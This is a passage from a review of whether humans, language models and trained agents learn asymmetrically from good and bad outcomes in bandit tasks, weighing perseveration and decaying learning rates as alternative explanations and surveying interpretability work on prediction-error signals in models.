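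|---|---|---|---|
| 143 people in a new online experiment | 4.70 | 2.26 | −0.54 |
| 20 people in Palminteri's 2017 experiment | 2.36 | 1.35 | 0.15 |
| 16 people in a 2012 experiment by Yael Niv and others | −3.07 | −3.06 | −2.84 |

In the first two experiments, the positivity bias vanished once the model allowed for habits that go back several choices. Palminteri's group had checked for perseveration, but only for the effect of the last choice. In the third experiment, participants learned more from bad news than from good, and they still did so under the hybrid model, so the gradual trace does not erase every asymmetry. Their task differed in that it included some forced choices and options that varied in risk.

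When people saw both outcomes, the confirmation bias disappeared in the online experiment, but a smaller one remained in Palminteri's data. A larger reanalysis, *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023), covered nine experiments with 363 people. Adding a gradual trace significantly reduced the bias, but it stayed above zero in most of the experiments and in the nine taken together.

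### When the correction is not enough

This might have settled the matter if the hybrid model measured both things accurately. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran, in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, found that with realistic amounts of data it does not. They took ten experiments from four published studies, including the two in which Sugawara and Katahira's online participants took part, and did the following:

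1. They fitted each person's choices with a model that has a choice trace but only one learning rate.
2. With the fitted values, they simulated 1,001 sets of choices per person. These simulated players have habits and no asymmetry.
3. They fitted the hybrid model to the simulated choices.

Fitting the hybrid model produced a false confirmation bias in nearly every experiment. Because the fit explained some of the repeated choices by unequal learning rates, it underestimated the habit.

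One reason is the fitting method, which often includes a prior that pulls φ towards zero. The learning rates then have to account for whatever the trace can no longer explain. Leaving out the prior reduced the problem but did not remove it, because estimates of this kind are only guaranteed to be accurate for very large amounts of data. In simulations of one common task, the false bias stopped being detectable at around 7,000 trials without the prior and about 100,000 with it, while the experiments typically had 200 to 400.

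Strong habits produce a large false confirmation bias, while a tendency to alternate produces only a small false bias in the opposite direction. The hybrid model's estimates still showed a confirmation bias in a simulated group that, on average, preferred to alternate.

Vidal-Perez and colleagues therefore compared the fitted bias with the false biases from their simulations instead of with zero. For an experiment with 20 participants, they repeatedly drew 20 of the false biases and averaged them, which shows how large an average bias can arise when nobody is biased. The bias was too large to explain this way in five of the ten experiments, or in four when they divided it by the sum of the two rates, another common measure. Taken together, the ten experiments gave strong evidence of a real bias.

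Of these studies, this one seems to treat habits most carefully, and its answer lies between the earlier ones. People probably learn somewhat more from outcomes that confirm their choices, but a single experiment with a few hundred trials is weak evidence for this. Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2025), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, likewise treat asymmetric updating and gradual perseveration as two processes, both detectable in people.

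### Rates that vary, and a reply to Godara

The simulated players in that test had constant learning rates, so it does not answer Godara's objection. Some earlier evidence from people suggested that changing rates matter. In *Learning From Success or Failure?* (Harada, 2020), 113 students each made 100 choices in the Iowa Gambling Task, in which two decks offer large gains but larger occasional losses and two are safer. When Harada assumed constant rates, the students seemed to learn more from good outcomes than from bad ones (t = 4.49), even after a correction for repeated choices. When Harada let the rates vary over time, the difference disappeared (t = −0.07).

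These rates did not fall steadily as a Bayesian's do. Each was pulled towards the size of the last prediction error:

new rate = η × |error| + (1 − η) × old rate,

where η is a constant between 0 and 1. The rate goes up after a surprise and down when predictions are good. Its average therefore depends partly on how large the gains and losses were, and doesn't measure quite the same thing as a constant rate. The model also wasn't better for everyone. Statistical tests favoured constant rates for some students and varying rates for others.

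*Genuine Learning Biases Persist After Accounting for Temporally Decreasing Learning Rates* reanalyzes six human datasets in reply to Godara's argument. Models with a learning bias predicted the choices better than a Bayesian model or models with decaying learning rates. The bias remained when a model included both bias and decay. In *Reply to Cecchi and Palminteri*, Godara (2026) continues to argue that researchers need to model how learning rates change over time.

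Godara showed that the standard method can find a bias where there is none. The reanalysis does not contradict this, but it shows that falling learning rates do not fully explain the results from these six datasets. That is good evidence about people, who may well forget, get bored or expect the machines to change, so that their learning rates never fall as far as 1/(n + 3).

A trained agent that comes close to the Bayesian optimum on machines with fixed payouts must behave as if its learning rates were falling, so a model with constant rates is wrong for it. An asymmetry fitted to such an agent's choices therefore needs more checking than one fitted to a person's. Constant rates may or may not suit a language model, since some of the models that Gupta and colleagues tested with coin flips behaved as if their rates levelled off.

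### What to check before believing an asymmetry

The simplest precaution is to put better rivals on the list: models with decaying rates, models with a gradual choice trace, and models with both, each with and without an asymmetry. One way to combine decay with asymmetry is to use the rates

κ₊/(n + 3) for positive errors and κ₋/(n + 3) for negative errors.

If κ₊ and κ₋ are both 1, the rule is the Bayesian one with a uniform prior. If the fit still gives a κ₊ clearly higher than κ₋, falling rates of this form are not the cause of the difference.

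Researchers should also simulate players with known parameters, fit the model to their choices, and check whether the fit recovers the known values. Ostwald and colleagues do this for parameters and also test whether model comparison picks the model that produced the data. The simulated games should be as short as the real ones. Sugawara and Katahira report correlations of 0.75 to 0.98 between true and recovered values, but a correlation can be high even if every estimate is too large by the same amount, and that kind of shift creates a false bias in a group average. It is therefore better to look at the errors themselves and to include simulated players with no asymmetry, among them a Bayesian. If the fitted asymmetry is as large for the Bayesian as for the real learner, the real learner's result is weak evidence that it updates asymmetrically.

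A third check is whether the order of outcomes affects the estimate. In the first table of this section, the asymmetric learner's estimate is 0.034 higher after "loss, win" than after "win, loss". In general, the difference is α₊ × α₋ × the size of the reward. It is larger, 0.11, for the learner with equal rates of 0.47, because the product of two rates with the same average is highest when they are equal. Exact Bayesian updating with a fixed payout gives no difference, so an order effect is evidence against it. But an order effect is not evidence of asymmetry, and a very asymmetric learner may show almost none.

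Comparing all four histories is more informative. For the asymmetric learner, changing the older outcome from a loss to a win raises the estimate by 0.22 if the recent outcome was a loss, but by only 0.03 if it was a win, because with a large learning rate for wins, a recent win overwrites most of what came before. For the learner with equal rates, the same change adds 0.12 in both cases. For a Bayesian, the increase also doesn't depend on the recent outcome. Katahira proposed a test of this kind for human data, using occasions when a player chose the same machine twice in a row to check whether the effect of the older reward on the next choice depends on the newer one.

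The test can give a false positive. Vidal-Perez and colleagues simulated an ordinary bandit task and found that players with equal learning rates produced the pattern that should indicate a bias, at every level of perseveration tested. This is probably because players' choices shape their histories. A player who stays with a machine after a loss tends to have had good results from it earlier, so the histories being compared differ in more than the last two outcomes.

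With a language model or a trained agent, researchers can avoid this problem by writing the histories themselves. They can present the same two choices of A with each of the four pairs of outcomes, keep everything earlier the same, and measure the probability of choosing A next. In the softmax model above, habits add the same amount to the log-odds of A in all four cases, so they cancel out of the comparison. A Bayesian learner's falling learning rates cancel out too. But the comparison may still mislead if the learner explores, or if its choices don't depend on its estimates in the way the softmax rule assumes.

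New tasks can also help distinguish between the explanations. Godara suggests adding a third machine at the end of a game in which both machines paid half the time. A biased learner should overrate its favourite by then, while a Bayesian's estimate should be close to one half. A new machine that pays 60% of the time might therefore attract the Bayesian but not the biased learner. However, the biased learner may also come to overrate the new machine while learning about it. One way to avoid this would be to tell the learner the new machine's payout rate.

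Vidal-Perez and colleagues propose a design with four machines whose payouts follow bell curves. Two pay 2 on average and two pay 1, and one machine in each pair has more variable payouts. Players first choose between a good and a bad machine and see both outcomes, so they mostly pick the good ones. A learner with a confirmation bias will give too much weight to the best payouts of the good machines and the worst payouts of the bad ones, and these are more extreme on the more variable machines. Afterwards, players choose between the two good machines, and between the two bad ones, without seeing outcomes. The biased learner should prefer the more variable good machine and the less variable bad one. Someone who just likes risk would choose the more variable machine in both pairs. Simulated players with habits and equal learning rates had no preference.

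## Comparing language models, people and trained agents on the same choices

In *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters*, Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) fitted the same learning models to a language model, people and small trained agents playing the same kinds of bandit game. All three seemed to learn more from good news about a machine they had chosen than from bad news. Schubert and colleagues concluded that asymmetric updating is a rational way to play these games. The fits are very similar, but Godara showed a year later that a learner that updates symmetrically can produce the same kind of fit.

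### Four casinos

In the simplest game, the prompt described four casinos, each with two slot machines that paid either 0.5 dollars or nothing. The language model would visit each casino 24 times, in random order, and had to collect as much money as possible over the 96 visits. The researchers then listed the earlier visits (for example, that Machine B in Casino 4 had delivered 0.5 dollars) and asked which of two machines the model would play next. After each answer, they drew the payout, added it to the list and sent the longer prompt. Both machines paid 25% of the time in one casino and 75% of the time in another. In the other two casinos, one machine paid 25% of the time and the other 75%.

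The model beat chance in every game only when the prompt was a gambling story that stated the possible rewards and the researchers drew the machines' letters at random. They left out I and U, which the model tended to pick, and X, Y and Z, which it tended to avoid.

The main model was Claude 1.2, an early Anthropic model, set to always give its most probable answer. (The paper's February 2024 preprint lists it as version 1.3 and reports almost the same results.) Over 50 runs, its average regret fell from 0.09 on the first visit to a casino to 0.05 on the last, an improvement similar to people's.

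Schubert and colleagues fitted each run with one constant learning rate, then with separate rates for positive and negative prediction errors. They turned the BIC scores into a posterior probability for each model, assuming equal odds beforehand:

P(model) = exp(−BIC/2) / the sum of exp(−BIC/2) over the models compared.

A lead of 5.5 BIC points gives a model a probability of 0.94, which was the average probability for the model with two learning rates. The fitted rates were 0.86 for positive prediction errors and 0.08 for negative ones.

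These are the rates from the worked example in the previous section, and they make a player very slow to give up on a machine that wins on its first pull. The machine must then lose eight times in a row before the player's estimate for it falls below the 0.25 given to an untried machine. Even a machine that wins only 25% of the time has just a 10% chance of losing all eight of those pulls. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would rate the same machine below an untried one after two losses.

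Schubert and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they repeated the game with seven other models: Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4 and four versions of Llama 2 (7 and 70 billion weights, each with and without chat training). It also remained when they gave Claude 1.2 casinos with three or four machines and different payouts. Among the Llama models, the gap between the two rates was about 0.21 larger in the chat versions, which had extra training on human ratings of their answers, than in the base versions. It was about 0.27 smaller in the 70-billion-weight models than in the 7-billion ones. Chat training may therefore strengthen the asymmetry, but it can't be the only source, because the base models show it too.

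### The same game with people

The human data came from *Behavioural and neural characterization of optimistic reinforcement learning* (Lefebvre, Lebreton and colleagues, 2017). Participants chose between abstract symbols with the same payout probabilities as the machines in the four casinos. Among 50 people who could win 0.50 euros or nothing, the average learning rates were 0.36 for good news and 0.22 for bad news. Among another 35 people who could win or lose 0.50 euros, the averages were 0.45 and 0.18.

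People's asymmetry was therefore much weaker than Claude's, but the averages combine two different groups. For 25 of the first 50 people, the model with a single rate had the better BIC, and fitting two rates gave nearly equal values, 0.45 and 0.41. The rates for the other 25 were 0.27 and 0.04.

The two halves chose the better symbol about equally often. But when both symbols in a pair paid equally, the people with unequal learning rates were more likely to settle on one of them. Lefebvre and colleagues treat this as evidence, independent of the fitted rates, that learning is biased. But a player with strong habits would also settle on one symbol, so it is weak evidence against the rival explanation.

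### Seeing both outcomes, and watching someone else play

In a second game, Schubert and colleagues also showed Claude, in some casinos, what it would have earned on the other machine. For example, a line of the record might state that on visit 1 Claude played Machine H and earned 1 point, and that it would have earned −1 on Machine E. In half the casinos, the two machines won 90% and 60% of the time, and in the other half they won 40% and 10% of the time. Each casino had its own prompt and 40 visits.

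Claude used the extra information. By the last visit, its regret was 0.02 in casinos that showed both outcomes and 0.07 in those that showed one. The fitted model now had four learning rates, two for each machine. The rate was higher for good news about the machine Claude had chosen, as before, and for bad news about the other machine. Because of this confirmation bias, Schubert and colleagues could merge the four rates into two, one for outcomes that supported Claude's choice and one for outcomes that counted against it. This simpler model had an average posterior probability of 0.93 when compared with the four-rate model.

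The last game tested whether it matters who makes the choice. In six of its twelve casinos, Claude made 40 choices of its own, and the record also included 40 visits by "someone else". The other player used both machines equally often, and the record showed only the outcome of the machine played. Claude again benefited from the extra information. Its final regret was 0.02, compared with 0.07 in casinos without the other player and 0.07 for people in the matching experiment.

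Claude's learning rates for its own choices were 0.36 for good news and 0.08 for bad news. For the other player's choices, a model with a single learning rate did better than one with two, with an average posterior probability of 0.78. Schubert and colleagues concluded that the asymmetry disappears when the language model has no control over the choice.

That conclusion is less secure than it sounds, because BIC penalises every extra parameter and so favours the simpler model. If the second rate made no difference to the fit, and each fit used all 240 of Claude's own choices in a run, the simpler model would have a posterior probability of about 0.94. The lower average of 0.78 suggests that the second rate did improve the fit in some runs.

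Claude's rate for good news about its own choices also fell from 0.86 in the first game to 0.36 in this one, although in both games it saw only the outcome of the machine it played. A language model's fitted rate evidently depends on the game, the wording of the prompt, or both.

Valérian Chambon and others had earlier run the human version of these two games. *Choice explains positivity and confirmation bias* reports that, across their four experiments, people showed the bias only for free choices. The bias did not depend on whether payouts were high or low, or on whether people chose by moving or by holding still. *Cost-benefit trade-offs in decision-making and learning* found, more generally, that people's learning rates were higher after free choices than after instructed ones.

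### Agents trained on the same games

Schubert and colleagues then trained an agent for each game, a small transformer with eight attention heads, using meta-reinforcement learning for 5,000 episodes. Each agent received its previous choice and reward, the time, and any other information the game provided, such as which casino it was in or whether someone else was choosing. The researchers drew new payout probabilities from a uniform distribution for every episode. They then tested the agents on the same games Claude had played.

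The agents had lower regret than both Claude and people in all three games, and their fitted learning rates followed the same pattern. They seemed to learn more from good news about their own choices than from bad news. In the first game, the model with two learning rates had a posterior probability of 0.97. When the agents saw the outcomes of both options, their confirmation bias was even stronger than Claude's. In the last game, the best model again had unequal rates for the agent's own choices and a single rate for the other player's, with a posterior probability of 0.85.

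Ortega and Mikulik's groups had argued that agents trained in this way should approximate Bayes-optimal players, which is why Schubert and colleagues regard the asymmetry as rational here. But they did not compare their agents with a computed optimum. The agents played better than Claude 1.2 and a group of volunteers, which is much weaker evidence that their play was close to optimal.

A detail of the training also matters. The formula for the agents' goal adds up all rewards equally, but training used a discount factor of 0.8 per step. In the first game, each step has a one-in-four chance of being in any given casino. All future visits to a casino together then have a weight of at most

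1/4 × (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …) = 1/4 × 4 = 1,

where the current visit also has a weight of 1. A player who wants the most money from 24 visits should care a great deal about finding the better machine early. Training rewarded this agent for exploring as though it had about one more visit to benefit from what it found. An agent with that goal may well settle for the first machine that pays, which would make it look less sensitive to losses than a player with the full 24 visits in mind.

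### Why the agents' asymmetry does not show that bias is rational

An exactly Bayesian player with the same prior as the agents updates symmetrically. This is a problem for Schubert and colleagues' conclusion however well their training worked. If the agents are close to optimal, they should update much as the Bayesian player does, and their unequal learning rates probably come from fitting constant rates to a learner whose rates fall. If the agents are far from optimal, they may really be asymmetric, but then they are not good evidence of what is rational.

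Earlier simulations by Lefebvre and others (2022) give some support to the idea that a bias could be useful. Optimistic learners did best when payouts were rare, and pessimistic ones did best when payouts were common. The table shows why, using two machines from each kind of casino in the second game. It gives the difference between the two average estimates once they have settled, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth 0.

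| Payout probabilities | Equal rates | Good-news rate three times as high | Bad-news rate three times as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 40% | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| 60% and 90% | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.42 |

A wider gap makes it easier to stay with the better machine. But these simulations compared only learners with constant learning rates. A learner whose rates fall over time can also avoid unnecessary switching, without any bias, and Godara suggests that this is why studies that assume constant rates find a benefit from confirmation bias. Schubert and colleagues knew about this restriction and trained agents partly to get around it, but the models they then used to describe the agents also assumed constant rates.

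If the asymmetry is an adaptation of this kind, the table suggests that it should reverse in the casinos that pay 60% and 90% of the time. Chambon's group found no dependence on payout rate in people. To test this in Claude and the agents, one could fit the high-paying and low-paying casinos separately, provided each set contains enough choices for a reliable estimate.

Schubert and colleagues did not fit a model with decaying rates or with perseveration, either in the paper or in its appendices. A footnote mentions Bayesian models as an alternative that others have used for people. They acknowledge that another process could be producing the pattern, but add that human experiments had not yet substantiated opposing interpretations. That claim was too reassuring even in 2024, because Sugawara and Katahira had published their results on habits three years earlier.

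It is unknown how much of the agents' asymmetry is an artefact. Godara's analysis covers players who see both outcomes, so it applies most directly to the second game. He expects a similar analysis to work when players see only one outcome, but does not carry it out. Those players also have to explore, which could change the size of the false bias. One could check this by having a Bayesian player play the four casinos and fitting the model with two rates to its choices. Schubert and colleagues have published their code, so this should not be difficult.

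Falling learning rates seem a less likely explanation for Claude. If it stays with a machine through a long run of losses while the other machine is untried, it isn't playing like a Bayesian. Perseveration is a better candidate. The fitting method may also exaggerate the asymmetry, because its prior favours moderate values of β, with an average of 6. At β = 6, even the largest possible difference between two estimates, 0.5, gives the preferred machine only a 95% chance of being chosen. To fit a player that almost never switches, the estimates have to be as far apart as possible, and unequal learning rates help to separate them.

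### Does it matter who made the choice?

The difference between Claude's own choices and someone else's is good evidence for a real bias if any false asymmetries created by the fitting method would appear in both kinds of choice. But the method might create them in only one kind.

Suppose a player estimates machine A at 0.6 and machine B at 0.4, with a win worth 1 and a loss 0. The table shows A's lead after a few more outcomes, calculated with Claude's rates from the last game and, for comparison, with the average of those rates.

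| What happens next | Rates of 0.36 and 0.08 | Both rates 0.22 |
|---|---|---|
| The player chooses A twice, and it wins and then loses | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Someone else plays both machines twice, and each wins and then loses | 0.12 | 0.12 |

When the player chooses which machine to play, unequal rates raise machine A's lead from 0.20 to 0.28, and equal rates lower it to 0.14. When someone else plays both machines equally often, A's lead shrinks by about the same amount whether the rates are equal or unequal. Unequal rates therefore help the favoured machine keep its lead only through the player's own choices.

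A player may stick with a favourite option out of habit, or because its learning rates have fallen. A model that includes neither process can reproduce this behaviour by using unequal learning rates for the player's own choices, but unequal rates for the other player's choices barely improve its fit. The fitted rates could therefore be unequal for free choices and equal for forced ones, even if the player learns in the same way from both.

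No published simulation seems to have tested this argument for these games, but the results from the trained agents make it more plausible. A payout is just as informative when someone else picked the machine, and the agents' training gave them no obvious reason to treat it differently. They also have no sense of ownership to protect. Yet their fits showed the same difference between free and forced choices as the fits for Claude and people.

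*Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* still found some of the bias in people after correcting for habits, but nobody appears to have done the same analysis for a language model.

### A model's attachment to its own answer

Language models sometimes treat their own choices differently. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's open model Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. A second prompt offered advice, supposedly from another language model with a stated accuracy, and let Gemma answer again. This prompt either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx".

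Gemma changed its first answer 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden, but only 13.1% of the time when it was visible. Seeing the answer also made Gemma more confident when the prompt contained no advice. Simple copying does not explain this, because Gemma changed the answer 74.5% of the time on easy questions where the researchers displayed a wrong answer as its own.

The researchers then told Gemma that the first answer came from a different model of similar size. The effect disappeared, and Gemma changed the answer in 31.3% of cases when it was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when they could see them.

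A similar attachment could affect the casino games, where the record lists the machines "you played". It would make Claude repeat its own choices but not someone else's. It could arise without any difference in how Claude learns from wins and losses, because in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment the attachment appeared even without new evidence.

Given new evidence, Gemma showed the opposite of confirmation bias. With its first answer hidden, advice that agreed with that answer changed Gemma's confidence by about 1.1 times as much as a Bayesian's, while opposing advice changed it by about 2.6 times as much. Suppose Gemma is 80% confident and a model with 70% accuracy disagrees. A Bayesian's confidence would fall to 63%. A fall 2.6 times as large would take Gemma's to about 36%, enough to change its answer.

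Advice differs from a slot machine payout, though, because it can contradict the model. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may make models too ready to give way when someone contradicts them. They also could not test whether Gemma gave extra weight to advice that agreed with it when its first answer was visible, because its confidence was already close to the maximum.

Schubert and colleagues' last game changes both who made the choice and how often each machine was played. A cleaner experiment would keep the sequence of machines and payouts fixed and change only "you played" to "someone else played". If this made Claude more willing to switch machines, attribution would have an effect of its own. Comparing different sequences of wins and losses under both wordings would then show whether attribution changes how Claude learns or only its tendency to repeat choices.

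### Related results, with the same gap

Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, found a similar asymmetry in GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral. They used five bandit tasks that showed the outcomes of all the machines. With their standard prompt, the average learning rate was 0.48 for outcomes that confirmed a choice and 0.17 for outcomes that contradicted it. Their results make the pattern more robust across tasks, but their fits did not include decaying learning rates or habits either. They point out that a model that learns more from confirming outcomes tends to repeat earlier choices.

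Their main finding was a different bias. In one task, the models learned about machines in fixed pairs. The machines in one pair paid $21 and $24 on average, and those in another paid $27 and $30. The models then chose between machines from different pairs, without seeing any more outcomes. A learner that knew the actual payouts would prefer the $27 machine to the $24 one, but a learner that had mainly learned which machine was better in each pair might prefer the $24 machine.

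In this task, a perfect player would pick the machine that ranked higher in its own pair in 62.5% of all such choices. The language models did so in 72% of them, and in 93% when the prompt explicitly compared the two outcomes after each round. Across all five tasks, these comparisons raised the models' accuracy within the original pairs from 75% to 82%, but lowered their accuracy on the later choices from 77% to 73%.

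A single sentence in the prompt can change what a language model appears to have learned. This relative coding does not explain the asymmetric rates, because the model that produced the 0.48 and 0.17 already allowed for it. Habit is harder to rule out, because the language model had usually chosen the better machine in each pair more often.

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, looked more directly at how rarely language models switch. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek chose between two planets that might hold gold, in 200 games of 100 choices for each condition. When both planets gave gold 25% of the time, people in an earlier experiment had split their choices about evenly. With the least random settings, the language models chose one planet at least 80% of the time in 90–97% of games, and switched after only 3–9% of losses. When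 one planet gave gold 75% of the time and the other 25%, the same persistence helped, and the models chose the better planet 95–98% of the time.

The labels may be part of the problem. The planets were always called X and Y, and the models nearly always started with X. If X happened to give rewards early on, they had little reason to switch. Settings that made the models' output more random led to more switching but also more invalid answers, so some of the added variety was probably noise rather than exploration.

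The researchers fitted these choices with a single learning rate, so the fit does not test for asymmetry. The learning rate was low (0.09–0.22 when the planets paid equally), and β was close to the allowed maximum of 5. The fit seems to miss some of the rigidity. If a win counts as 1, the estimate for a planet that pays 25% of the time settles around 0.25, while an untried planet stays at the starting value of 0. At β = 5, the fitted model would switch about 22% of the time, far more often than the language models did. Either the limit on β was too low, or the language models tend to repeat their previous choices (perseveration), which the fit leaves out. Wang and colleagues believe that the high β reflects real determinism, but they propose adding perseveration to the model to check.

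Across these studies, language models clearly tend to stay with a machine after a loss, but it is much less clear why. Schubert and colleagues fitted this behaviour with a low learning rate for outcomes that were worse than expected, while the planet study fitted it with a single low learning rate and very consistent choices. Neither study compared its account with a model of habits, so we can't tell from the fits which description is right.

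No one seems to have directly replicated the casino experiments on models released in 2026, either. The original results may not hold for models that reason at length before answering. In earlier work by Hayes and colleagues, asking a model to estimate the expected payoffs before choosing almost eliminated the relative bias. A similar instruction might weaken the asymmetry in the casino games by making a model count its wins and losses.

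Schubert and colleagues are cautious about generalising from slot machines to more natural settings, and leave open whether language models would also update asymmetrically when doing so reduces their reward. They propose looking for neurons that respond to negative prediction errors, to test whether the fitted learning rates correspond to anything inside a model. Switching these neurons off should make the model more optimistic, and swapping their activity with that of neurons for positive errors should make it pessimistic. Outside researchers can try this on Llama 2, which showed the same asymmetry, but not on Claude, because its weights are private.

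## Looking inside: do the internal computations match?

Like the coin-predicting networks described earlier, a language model and a trained agent could make identical choices in different ways. For example, one learner might estimate a machine's payout by starting from 0 and moving its estimate by half of each prediction error. After outcomes of 1, 0 and 1, its estimate goes to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.625. A second learner keeps no running estimate. When it has to choose, it computes a weighted sum of the past rewards, with a weight of 1/2 for the latest, 1/4 for the one before and 1/8 for the one before that. It also gets 0.625, and the two learners agree after any sequence of outcomes. The second method never computes a prediction error, and it would suit a transformer, which can attend to the whole record of rewards at once.

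Researchers could not tell these two learners apart by fitting models to their choices. They would have to find the prediction error in the activations, change it, and check that behaviour changes as predicted. If they cancelled the error after the last win, the first learner's estimate would stay at 0.25, whereas the second learner computes no error that they could cancel.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

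A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a quantity from a network's activations. A linear probe predicts the quantity as w · h + c, where h is the activation vector at some layer and position, and w and c are fitted to examples. If the probe works on new examples, the activations contain the information. But the network may not use that information, and the probe may succeed for a different reason than the researchers think.

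*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) gives an example of the second problem. A language model wrote ordinary-looking text while Jerpelea nudged its activations in one of eight directions at each token. The direction stayed the same 95% of the time and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the text and used a linear probe to look for the beliefs of an ideal Bayesian reader, meaning the probability of each direction given the text so far. The probe explained 49% of the variance in these beliefs. But it explained 41% in a second transformer, trained on text for which the direction had jumped at random, so most of the probe's success didn't depend on the transformer having learned the ring.

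A probe finds only what researchers train it to find. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for recurring patterns without being told what they mean. This is useful because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The SAE is a small network that turns an activation vector h into a long list of features f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds h from them. Its training minimises

|h − rebuilt h|² + β (Σ fᵢ)²,

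where no feature can be negative and β sets the penalty for using many features at once. Because this training uses no information about rewards, a feature that tracks prediction errors is somewhat better evidence than a probe trained to predict them. However, researchers usually search many features for the best match, and the network may not work with the same units as the SAE. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, note that SAEs often recover only noisy or very local concepts, which is a concern when a game's record stretches over hundreds of tokens.

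Interventions test whether a pattern affects behaviour. Researchers can set a feature to zero (a lesion), multiply it, or add a chosen direction to the activations (steering). A drop in performance after a lesion is fairly weak evidence, since most kinds of damage lower performance. The evidence is stronger if behaviour changes in a specific, predicted way and an equally large change elsewhere has no such effect.

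Steering can also change more than researchers intend. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions came close to the true distribution. As the mean of the numbers varied, the model's activations followed a curved path. The researchers also steered the activations in a straight line from those for a mean of 300 towards those for a mean of 700. Halfway along, the predictions had a mean of 500 but far too wide a spread, because the straight line had left the curved path. Steering along the path kept the spread much closer to correct.

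### Signals like prediction errors in Llama

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) used SAEs and lesions to look for temporal-difference (TD) errors in Llama 3 70B, an open model with 80 layers. Three of them had also worked on the casino experiments.

In the first task, Llama chose Left or Right, which led to an apple or an orange but earned no points. It then chose Left or Right again and received points. Llama played 100 games of 30 rounds each, with random choices in the first seven rounds to help it explore. It did better than chance and often found the best route, while the version with 8 billion weights stayed around chance.

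The researchers compared Llama's choices with Q-learning, a form of TD learning that estimates the value of each action in each state. Its error is

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where the maximum is over the actions available in the next state. Suppose the best payout is 9 points after the apple and 6 after the orange. With γ = 0.99, a Q-learner comes to value the first step towards the apple at 0.99 × 9 = 8.91 and the step towards the orange at 5.94. A myopic learner, with γ = 0, values both at 0 and can only guess.

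Q-learning fitted Llama's choices better than the myopic model, with a negative log-likelihood of 2,729 against 2,864 (lower is better). The difference was statistically significant, but the typical probability per choice differed by only 2–3%. A model that repeats past actions scored 5,745, worse than chance. This is weak evidence against perseveration, because a model that could set the strength of its habit to zero would never do worse than chance. Demircan and colleagues suggest adding repetition to the Q-learning model.

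They then trained a separate SAE for each layer on activations recorded just before each choice. To produce large TD errors, they included games where the rewards or routes changed halfway through. One feature in layer 34 correlated with the TD error at 0.58, so the two shared about a third of their variance. This correlation may slightly overstate the match, since the researchers averaged the TD error over the last four steps partly because that fitted the activations well.

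Two more tasks tested whether the result was specific to this game. In one, Llama read the moves of a Q-learning agent in a five-by-five grid and had to predict the next move. The agent got +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for any other step. In the other, which had no rewards, Llama read a list of words produced by a random walk among 15 words in three groups. Each word had four possible successors, so even a perfect predictor would have only 25% accuracy.

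| Task | Correlation with TD error | Features set to zero | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple and orange | 0.58 | One, in layer 34 | Fewer points, and choices less like Q-learning |
| Grid | At least 0.75 | Four, from layer 40 onwards | Worse predictions of the agent's moves |
| Word list | 0.60 | One, in layer 64 | Accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9% |

In the first two tasks, the researchers also lesioned the features least correlated with the TD error, with little effect. This is a useful control, but those features may also be less active, in which case setting them to zero removes less. Multiplying the layer-34 feature by −10 weakened the match between later layers and both the Q-values and the TD errors, which supports the idea that later layers use the feature. The evidence would be even stronger if raising the feature after a bad outcome made Llama more likely to repeat the choice.

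Other controls tested simpler explanations. Llama predicted the grid agent's moves less well when the same moves came with random rewards, so it wasn't just memorising sequences of moves. A reviewer suggested that Llama might look up the best round so far and repeat its actions. This rule made much the same predictions as Llama in the small grid, but it stayed around chance in a seven-by-seven grid with random starting points, where Llama still learned.

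For the word list, Demircan and colleagues compared Llama's features with the successor representation, which records how often each word is expected to come up in future, with later visits discounted. TD learning can estimate it by counting visits instead of rewards. The features correlated with it at 0.62, compared with 0.49 for a plain table of transition probabilities. But the successor representation can also be calculated directly from a transition table T, as I + γT + γ²T² + … (where I is the identity matrix), so this result does not show that Llama uses TD learning. The errors are better evidence, because the TD error reached a correlation of 0.60, while the surprise of each transition reached only 0.18.

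The correlations also appeared in Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B, although neither played the apple and orange game as well as Llama did. These results are good evidence that Llama represents something like a TD error and that disturbing it impairs in-context learning. They are weaker evidence that Llama runs the TD algorithm, since nobody has traced how earlier layers compute the signal or how later layers use it to update values.

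### Value signals outside games

Language models also seem to keep track of how well they are doing on ordinary problems. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) used conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. In paragraphs by a player who had worked out the rule, they subtracted Qwen3-8B's average activations before the point where the rule was met from its average activations after that point. The resulting direction also separated activations before and after that point for 25 new rules.

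They then steered the model along this direction while it solved maths problems. Pushing one way made it backtrack less and say more often that its answer would be correct, and pushing the other way did the opposite. If steering only damaged the model, it would not be expected to produce these opposite effects. But raising the value of one option in a user's list did not make the model pick it more often. The direction seems to track confidence in what the model is doing, so it probably isn't an estimate of what a slot machine pays.

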